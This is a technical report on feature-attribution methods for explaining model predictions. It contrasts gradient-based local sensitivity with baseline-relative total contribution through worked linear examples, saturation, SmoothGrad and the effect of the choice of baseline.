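# Local sensitivity and total contribution in explanations of model predictions

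## Two questions about one prediction

A predictive model takes in facts about a case and returns a number. A bank's model may take an applicant's income and debts and return a probability of default. A forecasting model may take today's pressures and temperatures and return tomorrow's rainfall. Some models are simple enough to read directly, but a deep neural network's calculations involve thousands or billions of internal numbers that mean little to a person individually. Researchers have therefore built tools that explain a network's predictions without interpreting each of these numbers. These explanations very often give each input a score. The scores for a photograph form a heatmap over its pixels, and the scores for a loan application form a ranked list.

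People usually take a high score to mean that the input was important. This can mean either that a small change in the input would change the output a lot, or that the input contributed a lot to the output the model gave. These are separate properties, and a model with two inputs is enough to show the difference.

Some terms first. The inputs are *features*, written x₁, x₂ and so on, and the model is a function f that turns a list of features x into an output f(x). A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its *weight*, and adds up the products together with a constant, the *intercept*:

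f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … 

A *feature score* is any number that an explanation assigns to one feature. In a linear model, the weight wᵢ and the product wᵢxᵢ are both obvious candidates.

### The investment example

The distinction between the two scores, in the form that later papers took up, comes from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, a comparison of explanation methods that appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. Their illustration has no neural network in it. A linear model predicts an investor's total capital C in ten years from two sums, x₁ and x₂, that the investor puts in today:

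C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The weights determine where the next dollar should go. A dollar in the first investment becomes $1.05 and a dollar in the second becomes $10, no matter how much money is already in either.

Now suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $115,000, and the investor asks where that money came from.

| | First investment (x₁) | Second investment (x₂) |
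|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.05 | 10 |
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Weight × amount | $105,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of the $115,000 | 91% | 9% |

The first investment supplied nearly all of it, with a weight about a tenth the size of the other. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000. That is a slip: ten times a thousand is ten thousand, and only $10,000 brings the total to the $115,000 that the paper reports.)

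Both rankings are correct, but using one to answer the other's question leads to mistakes. An investor who relied on the 91% to decide where to put new money would choose the first investment and earn $8.95 less per dollar than from the other. If the investor instead used the weights to explain where the $115,000 came from, they would credit most of it to the investment that produced $10,000.

The two questions are easy to confuse even when the model's formula is visible. In *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, Rousseeuw (2024) asks whether anyone can see from the slopes and intercept of an ordinary regression which terms have the largest effect, or why one case has an unusually high prediction. He thinks people need help seeing this and proposes a plot.

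### When the order reverses

Take two features, i with the smaller weight and j with the larger, and let all the weights and values be positive. Feature i contributes more than feature j when

wᵢxᵢ > wⱼxⱼ

and dividing both sides by wᵢxⱼ gives

xᵢ / xⱼ > wⱼ / wᵢ

The order reverses once the ratio of the values exceeds the inverse ratio of the weights. In the investment example, the inverse ratio is 10/1.05, or about 9.52, so with $1,000 in the second investment, the first overtakes it at about $9,524. At $5,000, the first investment contributes $5,250 and the second contributes $10,000, so both scores still rank the second higher. The investor's $100,000 is more than ten times the crossing point. The weights are the same in each case, so they can't show on their own which investment made up more of the total.

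If some weights or values are negative, the same condition holds for their absolute values. A feature's weight and its contribution can also have opposite signs. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) has a small example that amounts to the model x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where the output is 2. The second feature has a weight of −1, so raising it lowers the output. Its contribution is (−1) × (−1) = +1, the same as the first feature's. The contribution is positive because the output is higher at x₂ = −1 than it would be at x₂ = 0, and raising x₂ towards zero removes that increase.

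Weights also depend on the units of the features. Both investments are in dollars, so their weights are comparable, but in most models the features have different units. Suppose the investor recorded the second investment in cents. Its value would rise to 100,000, and its weight would fall from 10 to 0.10, since each cent invested returns ten cents. Its contribution would still be $10,000. But the first investment would now have the larger weight, 1.05 against 0.10, even though the money and the model hadn't changed. *Visual interpretation*, an open textbook page, gives the same example with a person's height in metres and in centimetres. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of methods for geoscience, explains that a sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and a contribution in units of output. Contributions can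 therefore always be compared with each other, while weights can be compared only if the features share a unit or have been put on a common scale.

Even the answer to the question about change depends on the step size. If the investor adds one dollar to each investment, the second gives the larger gain. If the investor adds one percent to each, the first gives $1,050 and the second $100, because in this model a one percent change in a feature moves the output by one percent of that feature's contribution.

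### Two definitions

To find out what would change a model's output, we can measure the output's *local sensitivity* to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a very small amount and the other features stay fixed. This rate is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the given input, and the list of these rates for all the features is the *gradient*. In a linear model, the local sensitivity to a feature is that feature's weight.

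The *total contribution* of a feature answers the question "what made up this output?" It is the feature's share of the difference between this output and the output at a *baseline*, or reference input. In the investment example, the baseline is zero dollars in both investments. For a linear model and a baseline x′, the contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), or wᵢxᵢ when the baseline is zero.

Even the usual way of explaining a simple linear model's prediction involves a baseline. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* describes the common practice of multiplying each weight by its feature's value, and points out that the products add up to the prediction minus the intercept. The practice therefore compares the actual input with one that has no features. Giving something credit for a result means comparing the result with what would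 have happened without it, and somebody has to decide what "without it" means.

Papers differ on how much each question matters. Ancona and colleagues lean towards contribution, which they consider the usual aim of an explanation. They see local sensitivity as useful for working out how to alter an input to get a desired output, as in adversarial attacks, where someone changes an image very slightly so that the model misclassifies it. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* rates the two as equally valuable. The second view seems better, at least for the investor, who can't use the 91% to decide where to put a new dollar. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible position in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. From experiments on a network that imitates a small chaotic weather model, they conclude that the families of methods answer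 distinct questions and that there is no single true explanation that all of them approximate.

### "Local", "global" and "attribution"

The names for these two quantities vary across the literature. Ancona and colleagues call local sensitivity "local attribution", because it concerns tiny changes around the input, and total contribution "global attribution", because it concerns a feature's whole effect relative to a baseline that may be far away. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses the same terms, as do Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues add that people should compare local explanations only with local ones and global explanations only with global ones, and they warn that another paper defines "local" and "global" differently.

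The warning was needed because elsewhere in the field "local" generally means "about one prediction" and "global" means "about the model's behaviour over a whole dataset". Higgs and colleagues define the terms this way. Both of the investor's scores are local by that definition, since one describes how the output responds to changes around this input and the other describes how the output at this input is made up.

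Because a linear model's weights are the same at every input, they can be described as global. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) calls them the model's "(global) attribution", although Ancona and colleagues call the same numbers local. Ancona and colleagues also give a gradient method as their example of local attribution, whereas *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) judges plain gradients "unsuitable as local attribution methods for individual effects". These two papers agree about what gradients measure. In the later paper's regression example, the gradient scores for the linear effects stay close to one across cases, as expected for weights, so they cannot show how much a feature's particular value added to a particular prediction.

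*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026) uses another pair of terms, "local sensitivity" and "global relevance". The first has the same meaning as in this report. The second means how much a model relies on a feature to classify samples correctly, which concerns accuracy over many cases. A feature could therefore contribute heavily to one prediction and have little global relevance.

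The word "attribution" is also ambiguous, because many authors use it for any feature score. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, count the bare coefficients of a linear model as a natural feature attribution. According to *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025), people often class gradient methods as feature attribution although these methods do not produce attributions in the classical sense. Even "weight" can have two meanings. In its passage on linear models, The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog uses the word for the coefficient and, in the next sentence, for the coefficient times the feature's value. When a paper reports "local attributions", readers need to check whether its method multiplies by the feature's value or by that value's distance from a baseline.

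### What comes together in a linear model

Ancona and colleagues probably added to the confusion when they wrote in the original paper that local and global attributions accomplish two different tasks "that only converge when the model is linear". As a claim about the scores, this cannot be right, because their own investment model is linear and, as they observe, local and global attributions rank its two investments in opposite orders.

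In a linear model, the same weight can be used to answer both questions. The rate of change is the same everywhere, so the rate for the next dollar also applied to each of the 100,000 dollars before it, and multiplying the weight by the amount gives the exact contribution. In a nonlinear model, the rate at the input may differ from the rates between the baseline and the input, so the same multiplication gives only an estimate.

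Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare for computing contributions give identical scores when the model is linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a more general result for any method that meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, a feature that doesn't influence the model gets a score of zero, and a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each. For a smooth model, any such method gives each feature its local sensitivity times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also meets a continuity condition, the remainder is at most proportional to how strongly the model curves, so it is zero for a linear model, which has no curvature.

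In a linear model, a person who knows a feature's weight, value and baseline can calculate its contribution without further access to the model, but the weight alone is not the contribution. The two scores are equal if every feature is an on/off indicator with the value one and the baseline is zero. More generally, the two rankings must agree in a linear model if all the features are equally far from the baseline. If each investment is $1,000, the contributions are $1,050 and $10,000, in the same proportion as the weights. If the first investment is raised to $100,000, the order of the contributions reverses, although the model is still linear.

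## What local sensitivity measures and what it misses

To measure an output's local sensitivity to a feature, raise that feature by a small step h, hold the others fixed, and divide the change in the output by h. As h shrinks towards zero, the ratio settles on the partial derivative:

∂f/∂xᵢ = lim [f(…, xᵢ + h, …) − f(…, xᵢ, …)] / h, as h → 0

For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the change in f divided by the step in x is 7 for a step of 1, 6.1 for a step of 0.1 and 6.01 for a step of 0.01. As the step shrinks, this ratio approaches 6, the derivative at that point. At x = 10 the derivative is 20. Each value applies to only one input, so the derivative has to be computed again for any other input.

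An image classifier may take in more than a hundred thousand numbers. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks, can compute the derivatives of one output with respect to all of them in a single backward pass. The sizes of these derivatives, arranged in the shape of the image, form a *saliency map*. Its brightest pixels are the ones where a tiny change would affect the output most.

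### From chemistry to photographs

Scientists in fields such as medical diagnosis and ecology studied their models' derivatives long before deep learning, according to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017). *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) turned derivatives into a general method for explaining single predictions. The paper says that decision trees were then the only classifiers whose individual predictions came with explanations. Its "explanation vector" is the gradient of the probability that a model gives to a class. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how fast.

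For their main test, which came from drug discovery, they trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA. They described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. When they ranked the substructures by average derivative, nine of the ten that chemists knew to cause mutations came near the top. The five that chemists knew to counteract them had an average rank of 138 out of 142. The individual vectors also showed an exception that the averages hid. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but the derivative for epoxides was slightly below zero in almost all the steroids that contained one. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect, but the model had not been given that information.

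Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) and made the saliency map its standard form. They take the absolute value of each derivative and, for a colour image, keep the largest of a pixel's three channels. To test whether the maps show where an object is, they passed the brightest and darkest regions to a program that outlines objects, and entered the results in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, with no object locations marked.

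They began with a linear model, where they wrote that the size of a pixel's weight "defines the importance" of the pixel. Near any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives. That approximation is sound, but as the investment example shows, a weight defines the importance of a change in the pixel, and the pixel's contribution also depends on its value. *Robust Explainability*, a 2021 tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, repeats the confusion by describing the bare parameters of a linear model as the contributions of its features, which would make the first investment's contribution 1.05.

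### The case for gradients

Unlike any contribution score, the gradient needs no baseline, so nobody has to decide what a "missing" pixel or an absent air pressure would look like. Higgs and colleagues call pure gradients the only scores in their comparison that are "genuinely baseline-free". Gradients also describe the model at the actual input, whereas many contribution methods run it on half-erased photographs or other inputs unlike anything in its training data. Finally, gradients depend only on the function the model computes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that two networks with identical outputs everywhere have identical gradients, even if they are built differently, and that two well-known contribution methods of the time can give such networks different scores.

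The gradient is also the right quantity for someone who can make a small change to the input. A chemist with a promising but mutagenic compound wants to know which modification to try, and someone attacking an image classifier wants to know which pixels to change slightly.

Weather forecasters have the longest experience with local sensitivity. A forecasting model calculates tomorrow's atmosphere from today's. An *adjoint model* runs a linearised version of that calculation backwards to compute the derivative of one forecast quantity, such as the wind energy over a region, with respect to every temperature, wind and humidity value in the initial state. These derivatives, called the *adjoint sensitivity*, help forecasters trace forecast errors back to the initial state and choose where to make extra observations. Higgs and colleagues point out that a saliency map for a neural weather model,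 computed without taking absolute values, is the same mathematical object.

Because of the equivalence, researchers can make an independent check by comparing a neural model's gradients with those of a physics-based model. Higgs and colleagues review two such comparisons with opposite results. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the strengthening of the storm Xynthia was sensitive to the same narrow filament of moist air in both a neural model and a physical one. Tian and colleagues (2026) computed exact derivatives for the neural model GraphCast and found sensitivities where there is no physical reason for them, and sensitivities to moisture that were about ten times too large. These explanations described GraphCast correctly, but GraphCast had learned something wrong about the atmosphere.

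Gradients don't require a baseline, but they do require choosing the units of the features and the output to differentiate. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, that every method of scoring features relies on assumptions.

### Units and standardised features

As the example with cents showed, changing units can reverse the order of the weights without changing any contribution. If the new unit is c times as large as the old one, the derivative is multiplied by c and the value is divided by c, so their product stays the same. For example, recording the first investment in thousands of dollars raises its weight from 1.05 to 1,050, above the second investment's 10, but its contribution stays at $105,000.

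In a table of ages, incomes and blood tests, a ranking of the inputs by sensitivity depends partly on the units chosen for each one. This is hardly a problem for the pixels of a photograph, because they share a scale.

The usual remedy is to *standardise* each feature by subtracting its average over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. The derivative then gives the output's rate of change per standard deviation, which equals the original derivative times the standard deviation and is the same whether the feature was recorded in dollars or cents.

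But the ranking now depends on who else is in the dataset. Take the same investment model and two imaginary groups of investors:

| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: standard deviation | $50,000 | $500 |
| Group A: sensitivity per standard deviation | $52,500 | $5,000 |
| Group B: standard deviation | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Group B: sensitivity per standard deviation | $1,050 | $10,000 |

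For the same model and investor, the first investment scores higher in group A and the second scores higher in group B. Neither calculation uses the investor's own $100,000. Standardising does not make a sensitivity measure contribution, because someone in group A who had put nothing into the first investment would get the same score of $52,500 for it.

A change of one standard deviation may also be impossible in practice. Baehrens and colleagues standardised their substructure counts, and for a rare substructure one standard deviation can be a small fraction of a single group of atoms. A chemist can only add a whole group, and in a nonlinear model the derivative may not accurately predict the effect of doing so.

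### Saturation

A model's output can stop responding to a feature that helped to produce it. The standard example, from Sundararajan and colleagues, has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A model with a single feature, x, outputs x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. Its output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and x must account for the whole difference because it is the only feature. However, the local sensitivity to x at x = 2 is zero because the slope there is 0.

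The sensitivity of zero is correct, because raising x to 3 or lowering it to 1.5 would not change the output. It is misleading only if it is taken to mean that x played no part. If the model has a second feature, so that the output is f(x₁) + 0.1x₂, then at the input (2, 1) the sensitivities are 0 and 0.1, while the contributions relative to zero are 1 and 0.1. Ranking by sensitivity puts x₁ last, even though it supplied ten elevenths of the output.

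Baehrens and colleagues had already described this problem, using the example of three clusters side by side, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class peaks, so every derivative is zero, even though the horizontal position determines the class. They suggest using second derivatives, which would at least pick out the horizontal direction. But where the probability is completely flat, the second derivatives are zero too, and Baehrens and colleagues concede that the gradient then gives no meaningful explanation.

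A baseline solves the problem, but *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* objects that the score then depends on which baseline someone picks. In the example, x gets a contribution of 1 relative to a baseline of 0, and a contribution of 0 relative to a baseline of 1. The paper instead extends the explanation to the model's constants, and in this example its method credits the whole output to one of them.

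Saturation in the last step of a classifier is a milder problem. Many models compute a score s and convert it into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 6 gives a probability of 0.9975. The slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), which is about 0.0025 here and 0.25 at a score of 0. By the chain rule, each feature's sensitivity is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂s/∂xᵢ

Within one prediction, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so it shrinks all the sensitivities without changing their ranking. But the factor differs between predictions, which distorts comparisons between them. If a feature moves the score equally fast for two loan applicants, the sensitivity of the probability is about a hundred times as large for one on the borderline as for one with a score of 6. Averages over many cases will therefore mostly reflect the borderline ones.

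Differentiating the score instead of the probability removes the factor. With more than two classes, the choice can also alter the ranking. Classifiers then usually compute a score S for each class and turn the scores into probabilities P that add up to one, and the derivative for class c becomes

∂P_c/∂xᵢ = P_c · (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Pₖ · ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ)

The sum over classes differs from feature to feature, because a pixel can raise the probability of "cat" just by lowering the score for "dog". Simonyan and colleagues give this effect on the probability as their reason for using scores when they generate an image typical of a class. Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated probabilities, so the two papers that established the gradient as an explanation used different kinds of output.

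### Variation or value

Critics have a more basic objection, which would stand even if no model ever saturated. Montavon and colleagues make it in a few lines, and it comes apart into four steps:

1. To explain a prediction is to find the features that contributed to it, so the scores should account for the output f(x).
2. Sensitivity analysis, in the common form that they discuss, gives each feature the score (∂f/∂xᵢ)².
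3. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output can change near x.
4. That sum is not f(x), so the scores account for a variation in the output and not for the output itself.

They conclude that, for a network that detects cars, such scores show "what makes this image more/less a car" but not what makes it a car in the first place. Müller also co-wrote the 2009 proposal.

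The arithmetic is right. For the investor, the squared weights add up to 101.1 whether the predicted capital is $115,000 or nothing. Squaring doesn't cause this, since the plain weights also add up to 11.05 whatever the amounts. Adding a million dollars to every prediction would leave all the derivatives unchanged.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. They argue that a sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise the score, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The example is a little unfair, because filling in the rest of the rooster is a large change to many pixels at once, and a derivative doesn't reliably predict the effect of such a change.

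They also ran experiments comparing sensitivity with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Samek and Müller had helped to devise. LRP passes the output back through the network in shares that are meant to add up to it. On 5,040 photographs, they replaced small patches with random values, starting with the patches that a method scored highest. The class score fell much faster with LRP's rankings than with sensitivity's. On 4,154 text documents, deleting the highest-scoring words reduced accuracy more when the scores came from LRP. These results are good evidence against using sensitivities as contributions. They are not evidence that sensitivities fail to measure the effect of tiny changes, because erasing a patch or a word is a large change. Another complaint in the same paper, that sensitivity maps do not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, applies only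 to maps that drop the sign, which the 2009 explanation vectors kept.

Defenders of the gradient can reject the argument's first step by denying that everyone who wants an explanation wants the output divided among the inputs. Their best example is the handwritten digits in the 2009 paper. For an image of a "two", the explanation vector marks blank pixels where extra strokes would turn it into an "eight". Those pixels contribute nothing relative to a blank page, but someone who asks why the model chose "two" over "eight" needs to see them. The chemist and the forecaster also want to know about variation.

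The gradient is useful to people who want to know the effect of a small change, but it doesn't answer the general question of why a model made a prediction. Its early advocates offered it as an answer to that question. Baehrens and colleagues begin by asking which features made the model give its answer, which is a question about contribution. Later they say, correctly, that their vectors show which directions are locally most influential.

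### Averaging over nearby inputs

Plain saliency maps also tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over sky and grass. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually added a pattern of random noise to an image, too faint for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed markedly from one version to the next.

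Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined at edges, and the gradient jumps when the input crosses an edge. The function max(x₁, x₂), which Montavon and colleagues use as an illustration, has two such pieces. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the point (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at the point (1, 1.01). The output is 1.01 at both points, but all of the sensitivity has moved from x₁ to x₂.

SmoothGrad makes n copies of the input, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages the gradients:

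SG(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They judged this by eye because they had no true explanation to compare the maps with, and they admit that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network works. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging by eye favours explanations that match the viewer's expectations, whether or not they reflect how the network works.

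SmoothGrad averages the gradients of f over noisy copies of the input x. The average of many slopes is the slope of the average, so with enough copies SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a different model, whose output at x is the average of f over those copies. This holds only if the derivatives are averaged with their signs. For example, a function that zigzags finely between slopes of +1 and −1 is flat once smoothed, and the average of its signed derivatives is close to 0, but the average of their absolute values is 1.

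*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) defends the average by arguing that a sharply fluctuating slope means little at any single point. That may be true, but averaging gives up part of the original case for gradients, because the score no longer describes the model at exactly the input in question and someone has to choose the neighbourhood. If the features have different units, the same σ can be negligible for one and enormous for another.

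*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all, and describes the result as roughly the ordinary gradient plus terms in higher derivatives. For one feature, the first of these is

average of f′(x + ε) = f′(x) + (σ²/2) · f‴(x) + …

For a smooth function, this is the same average written as a series. The series doesn't work for a network made of linear pieces, because the network's higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The series then reduces to the plain gradient, while the actual average includes the slopes of neighbouring pieces.

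In a linear model, SmoothGrad gives the same result as the plain gradient, because every noisy copy of the input has the same gradient. Its scores generally do not add up to the output minus the output at a baseline. It also does little to correct for saturation. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the smoothed slope equals the probability that the noise pushes the input below 1. With σ = 0.4, a fifth of the range from 0 to 2, that probability is about 0.006. With σ = 1 it is about 0.16, still far below the input's contribution of 1 relative to a baseline of zero. It cannot exceed 0.5 for any σ, because half of the copies land above 2, where the slope is zero.

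## Total contribution and the choice of baseline

Nearly all the contributions calculated so far were relative to zero. An adviser could just as well compare the investor with another client, or with the investor's own position a year earlier, and in a linear model the calculation is no harder. Write down the model's output for the actual input x and for the baseline x′:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

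f(x′) = b + w₁x′₁ + w₂x′₂ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

f(x) − f(x′) = w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + w₂(x₂ − x′₂) + …

Each term on the right is one feature's total contribution, which is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called *completeness*. The intercept b appears in both outputs and cancels, so it is not part of any feature's contribution.

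Hardly anyone disputes this formula for linear models. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) calls it "canonical". *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the same rule for linear functions as part of a theory of how to divide up a change that has already happened. In its main example, a manufacturer's spending on a foreign part changes from one quarter to the next, and the managers want to divide the change among the amount bought, the price and the exchange rate. The previous quarter is the obvious baseline. A single prediction usually has no earlier state to compare it with, so someone has to choose a baseline.

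### The investor and a typical client

Suppose the adviser's typical client has $99,000 in the first investment and $200 in the second. The model predicts $105,950 for that client, which is $9,050 less than the investor's $115,000.

| | First investment | Second investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.05 | 10 | |
| Investor's amount | $100,000 | $1,000 | |
| Typical client's amount | $99,000 | $200 | |
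| Departure from the typical client | $1,000 | $800 | |
| Contribution relative to the typical client | $1,050 | $8,000 | $9,050 |
| Contribution relative to zero | $105,000 | $10,000 | $115,000 |

Changing the baseline from zero to the typical client reverses the order of the investments again. The first investment supplied 91% of the total relative to zero, but the second supplies 88% of the difference from the typical client. Both calculations use the same model, investor and local sensitivities.

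The first investment contributed far more before because its $100,000 was compared with zero. That amount is unremarkable compared with $99,000, whereas the $1,000 in the second investment, which looked small, is five times what the typical client holds. Whether an input is extreme depends on the baseline, and so does the claim that a feature with a small weight and a very large value can supply most of an output. The crossing rule still works if departures from the baseline replace values, so the first investment contributes more once its departure is over 9.52 times the second's. With the second departure at $800, that happens when the comparison client has less than about $92,400 in the first investment.

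Changing the baseline can also change the sign of a contribution. Suppose the baseline is a client with $120,000 in the first investment and $200 in the second, for whom the model predicts $128,000. The first investment then contributes −$21,000 and the second +$8,000. Money in the first investment still grows by five cents on the dollar. Its contribution is negative only because the investor has less money in it than the baseline client does.

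### Moving the zero point

Zero looks like a natural baseline for sums of money, but for many quantities it's an accident of the scale. Imagine a kiosk that predicts its ice-cream sales from the temperature and the number of visitors to the park:

sales = 20 + 4 · (temperature in °C) + 0.5 · (visitors)

On a day with 25°C and 300 visitors, the model predicts 20 + 100 + 150 = 270 sales. Multiplying weights by values credits 100 sales to the temperature and 150 to the visitors. Now the owner records the temperature in kelvins, which are the same size as Celsius degrees but start 273.15 degrees lower. The weight on temperature is still 4, and the intercept has to fall by 4 × 273.15 to keep the predictions the same:

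sales = −1,072.6 + 4 · (temperature in K) + 0.5 · (visitors)

The temperature is now 298.15, so its weight × value is 1,192.6 sales, nearly eight times the visitors' contribution. The intercept changes to offset this, so the prediction is still 270. Moving the zero point changes the product but not the weight, whereas changing dollars to cents changed the weights but not the products.

The two answers differ because they use different baselines. The Celsius version compares today with a day at freezing point, and the Kelvin version compares it with a day at absolute zero. If the owner instead compares today with a realistic day, such as one with 15°C and 200 visitors, the temperature contributes 40 sales and the visitors contribute 50. Converting to kelvins changes that day's temperature to 288.15 K, but the difference from today is still 10 degrees, so the contributions are the same.

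Sun and Sundararajan make this a requirement, which they call Affine Scale Invariance. Contributions should stay the same when someone changes a variable's unit and zero point and converts the model, input and baseline to match. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists the same property as desirable, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates it with a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The linear formula meets the requirement with any baseline.

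### Shifted pixels and a hidden cat

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed what happens when the baseline stays behind. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 for blank to 1 for full ink. Then they built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. It had the same weights, but each unit in the first layer got a new bias, which plays the part of the intercept. If m is the shift and b₁ the old bias, the new one is

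b₂ = b₁ − w · m

For a shifted image x + m, the unit then computes w · (x + m) + b₂ = w · x + b₁, the same value that the first network's unit computes for x. All later computations are therefore identical in the two networks. Both classified 98.3% of the images correctly, and their gradients matched at every pair of corresponding inputs. Kindermans and colleagues argued that explanations of the two networks should match as well, and called this requirement *input invariance*.

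They compared heatmaps from several families of methods. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by each feature's change from the baseline. Deep Taylor Decomposition generalizes LRP by comparing each unit's inputs with a reference point, which is zero in LRP. Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet modify the backward pass to highlight the patterns a network responds to.

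| Method | Baseline or reference point | Same heatmap after the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | None | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Zero | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Zero | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Black image (the lowest pixel value in the data) | Yes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | Zero | No |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | Calculated from the data (PatternAttribution) | Yes |

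SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging.

The methods that failed all use zero as their reference, which represents a different image in each encoding. An image of zeros is a blank page in the first encoding but a page covered in ink in the second, where blank pixels are −1 and full ink is 0. Gradient × input therefore gives a score of exactly zero to the blank background in the first encoding and to the darkest strokes in the second. The black image passed the test because Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value after the shift, so this baseline moved with the data.

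The black baseline also failed when they added a less regular shift, a checkered pattern, to every image. A uniformly black picture no longer matched the new background, and the pattern showed up in the heatmaps. They could also choose the heatmap in advance. For gradient × input to produce a chosen picture s from an image x, the shift m has to satisfy gradient × (x + m) = s, which they could solve for m. They chose a hand-drawn cat and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The network still classified the digit as before, but the cat appeared in the heatmaps of all the contribution methods in the test except PatternAttribution, which works out its reference from how inputs and outputs vary together.

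Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the black baseline moves with the data and the zero baseline doesn't. Tan repeated the test, shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the pixels, and got the original explanation back. For uniform shifts, then, the explanation had changed because the baseline hadn't moved with the data. Tan reports that the same repair did not work for a cross-shaped shift, but Integrated Gradients itself can't be the cause. In the appendix to *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan prove that a class of methods, including the ones behind Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, satisfies Affine Scale Invariance, and their proof allows a different shift for each variable. If the input and the baseline shift by the same pattern and the biases are adjusted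 to match, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so do the gradients along the path between them.

The reply is right about the mathematics. Zero stands for a different picture in each encoding, so the two explanations compare the digit with different baselines and need not agree. The cat example is still a fair warning about practice, because an analyst who receives a finished model and a tool with a default baseline of zero may never learn what zero stands for. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data beforehand in a way that cancels the shift would have fixed the problem for many of the methods, though they don't consider this a general solution.

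### Choosing what to compare with

A baseline of zero compares the case with one in which every feature is zero. That makes sense when zero means that something is absent, as with money invested or words in a document, but much less sense when the numbers are codes for categories. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model with height, weight and gender as features, and applies it to a man. Gender contributes nothing to his prediction if the dataset codes men as 0, but −10 if it codes men as 1, although the man and the model are the same. Depending on the coding, a reader could conclude that gender plays no part or that being male lowers the prediction.

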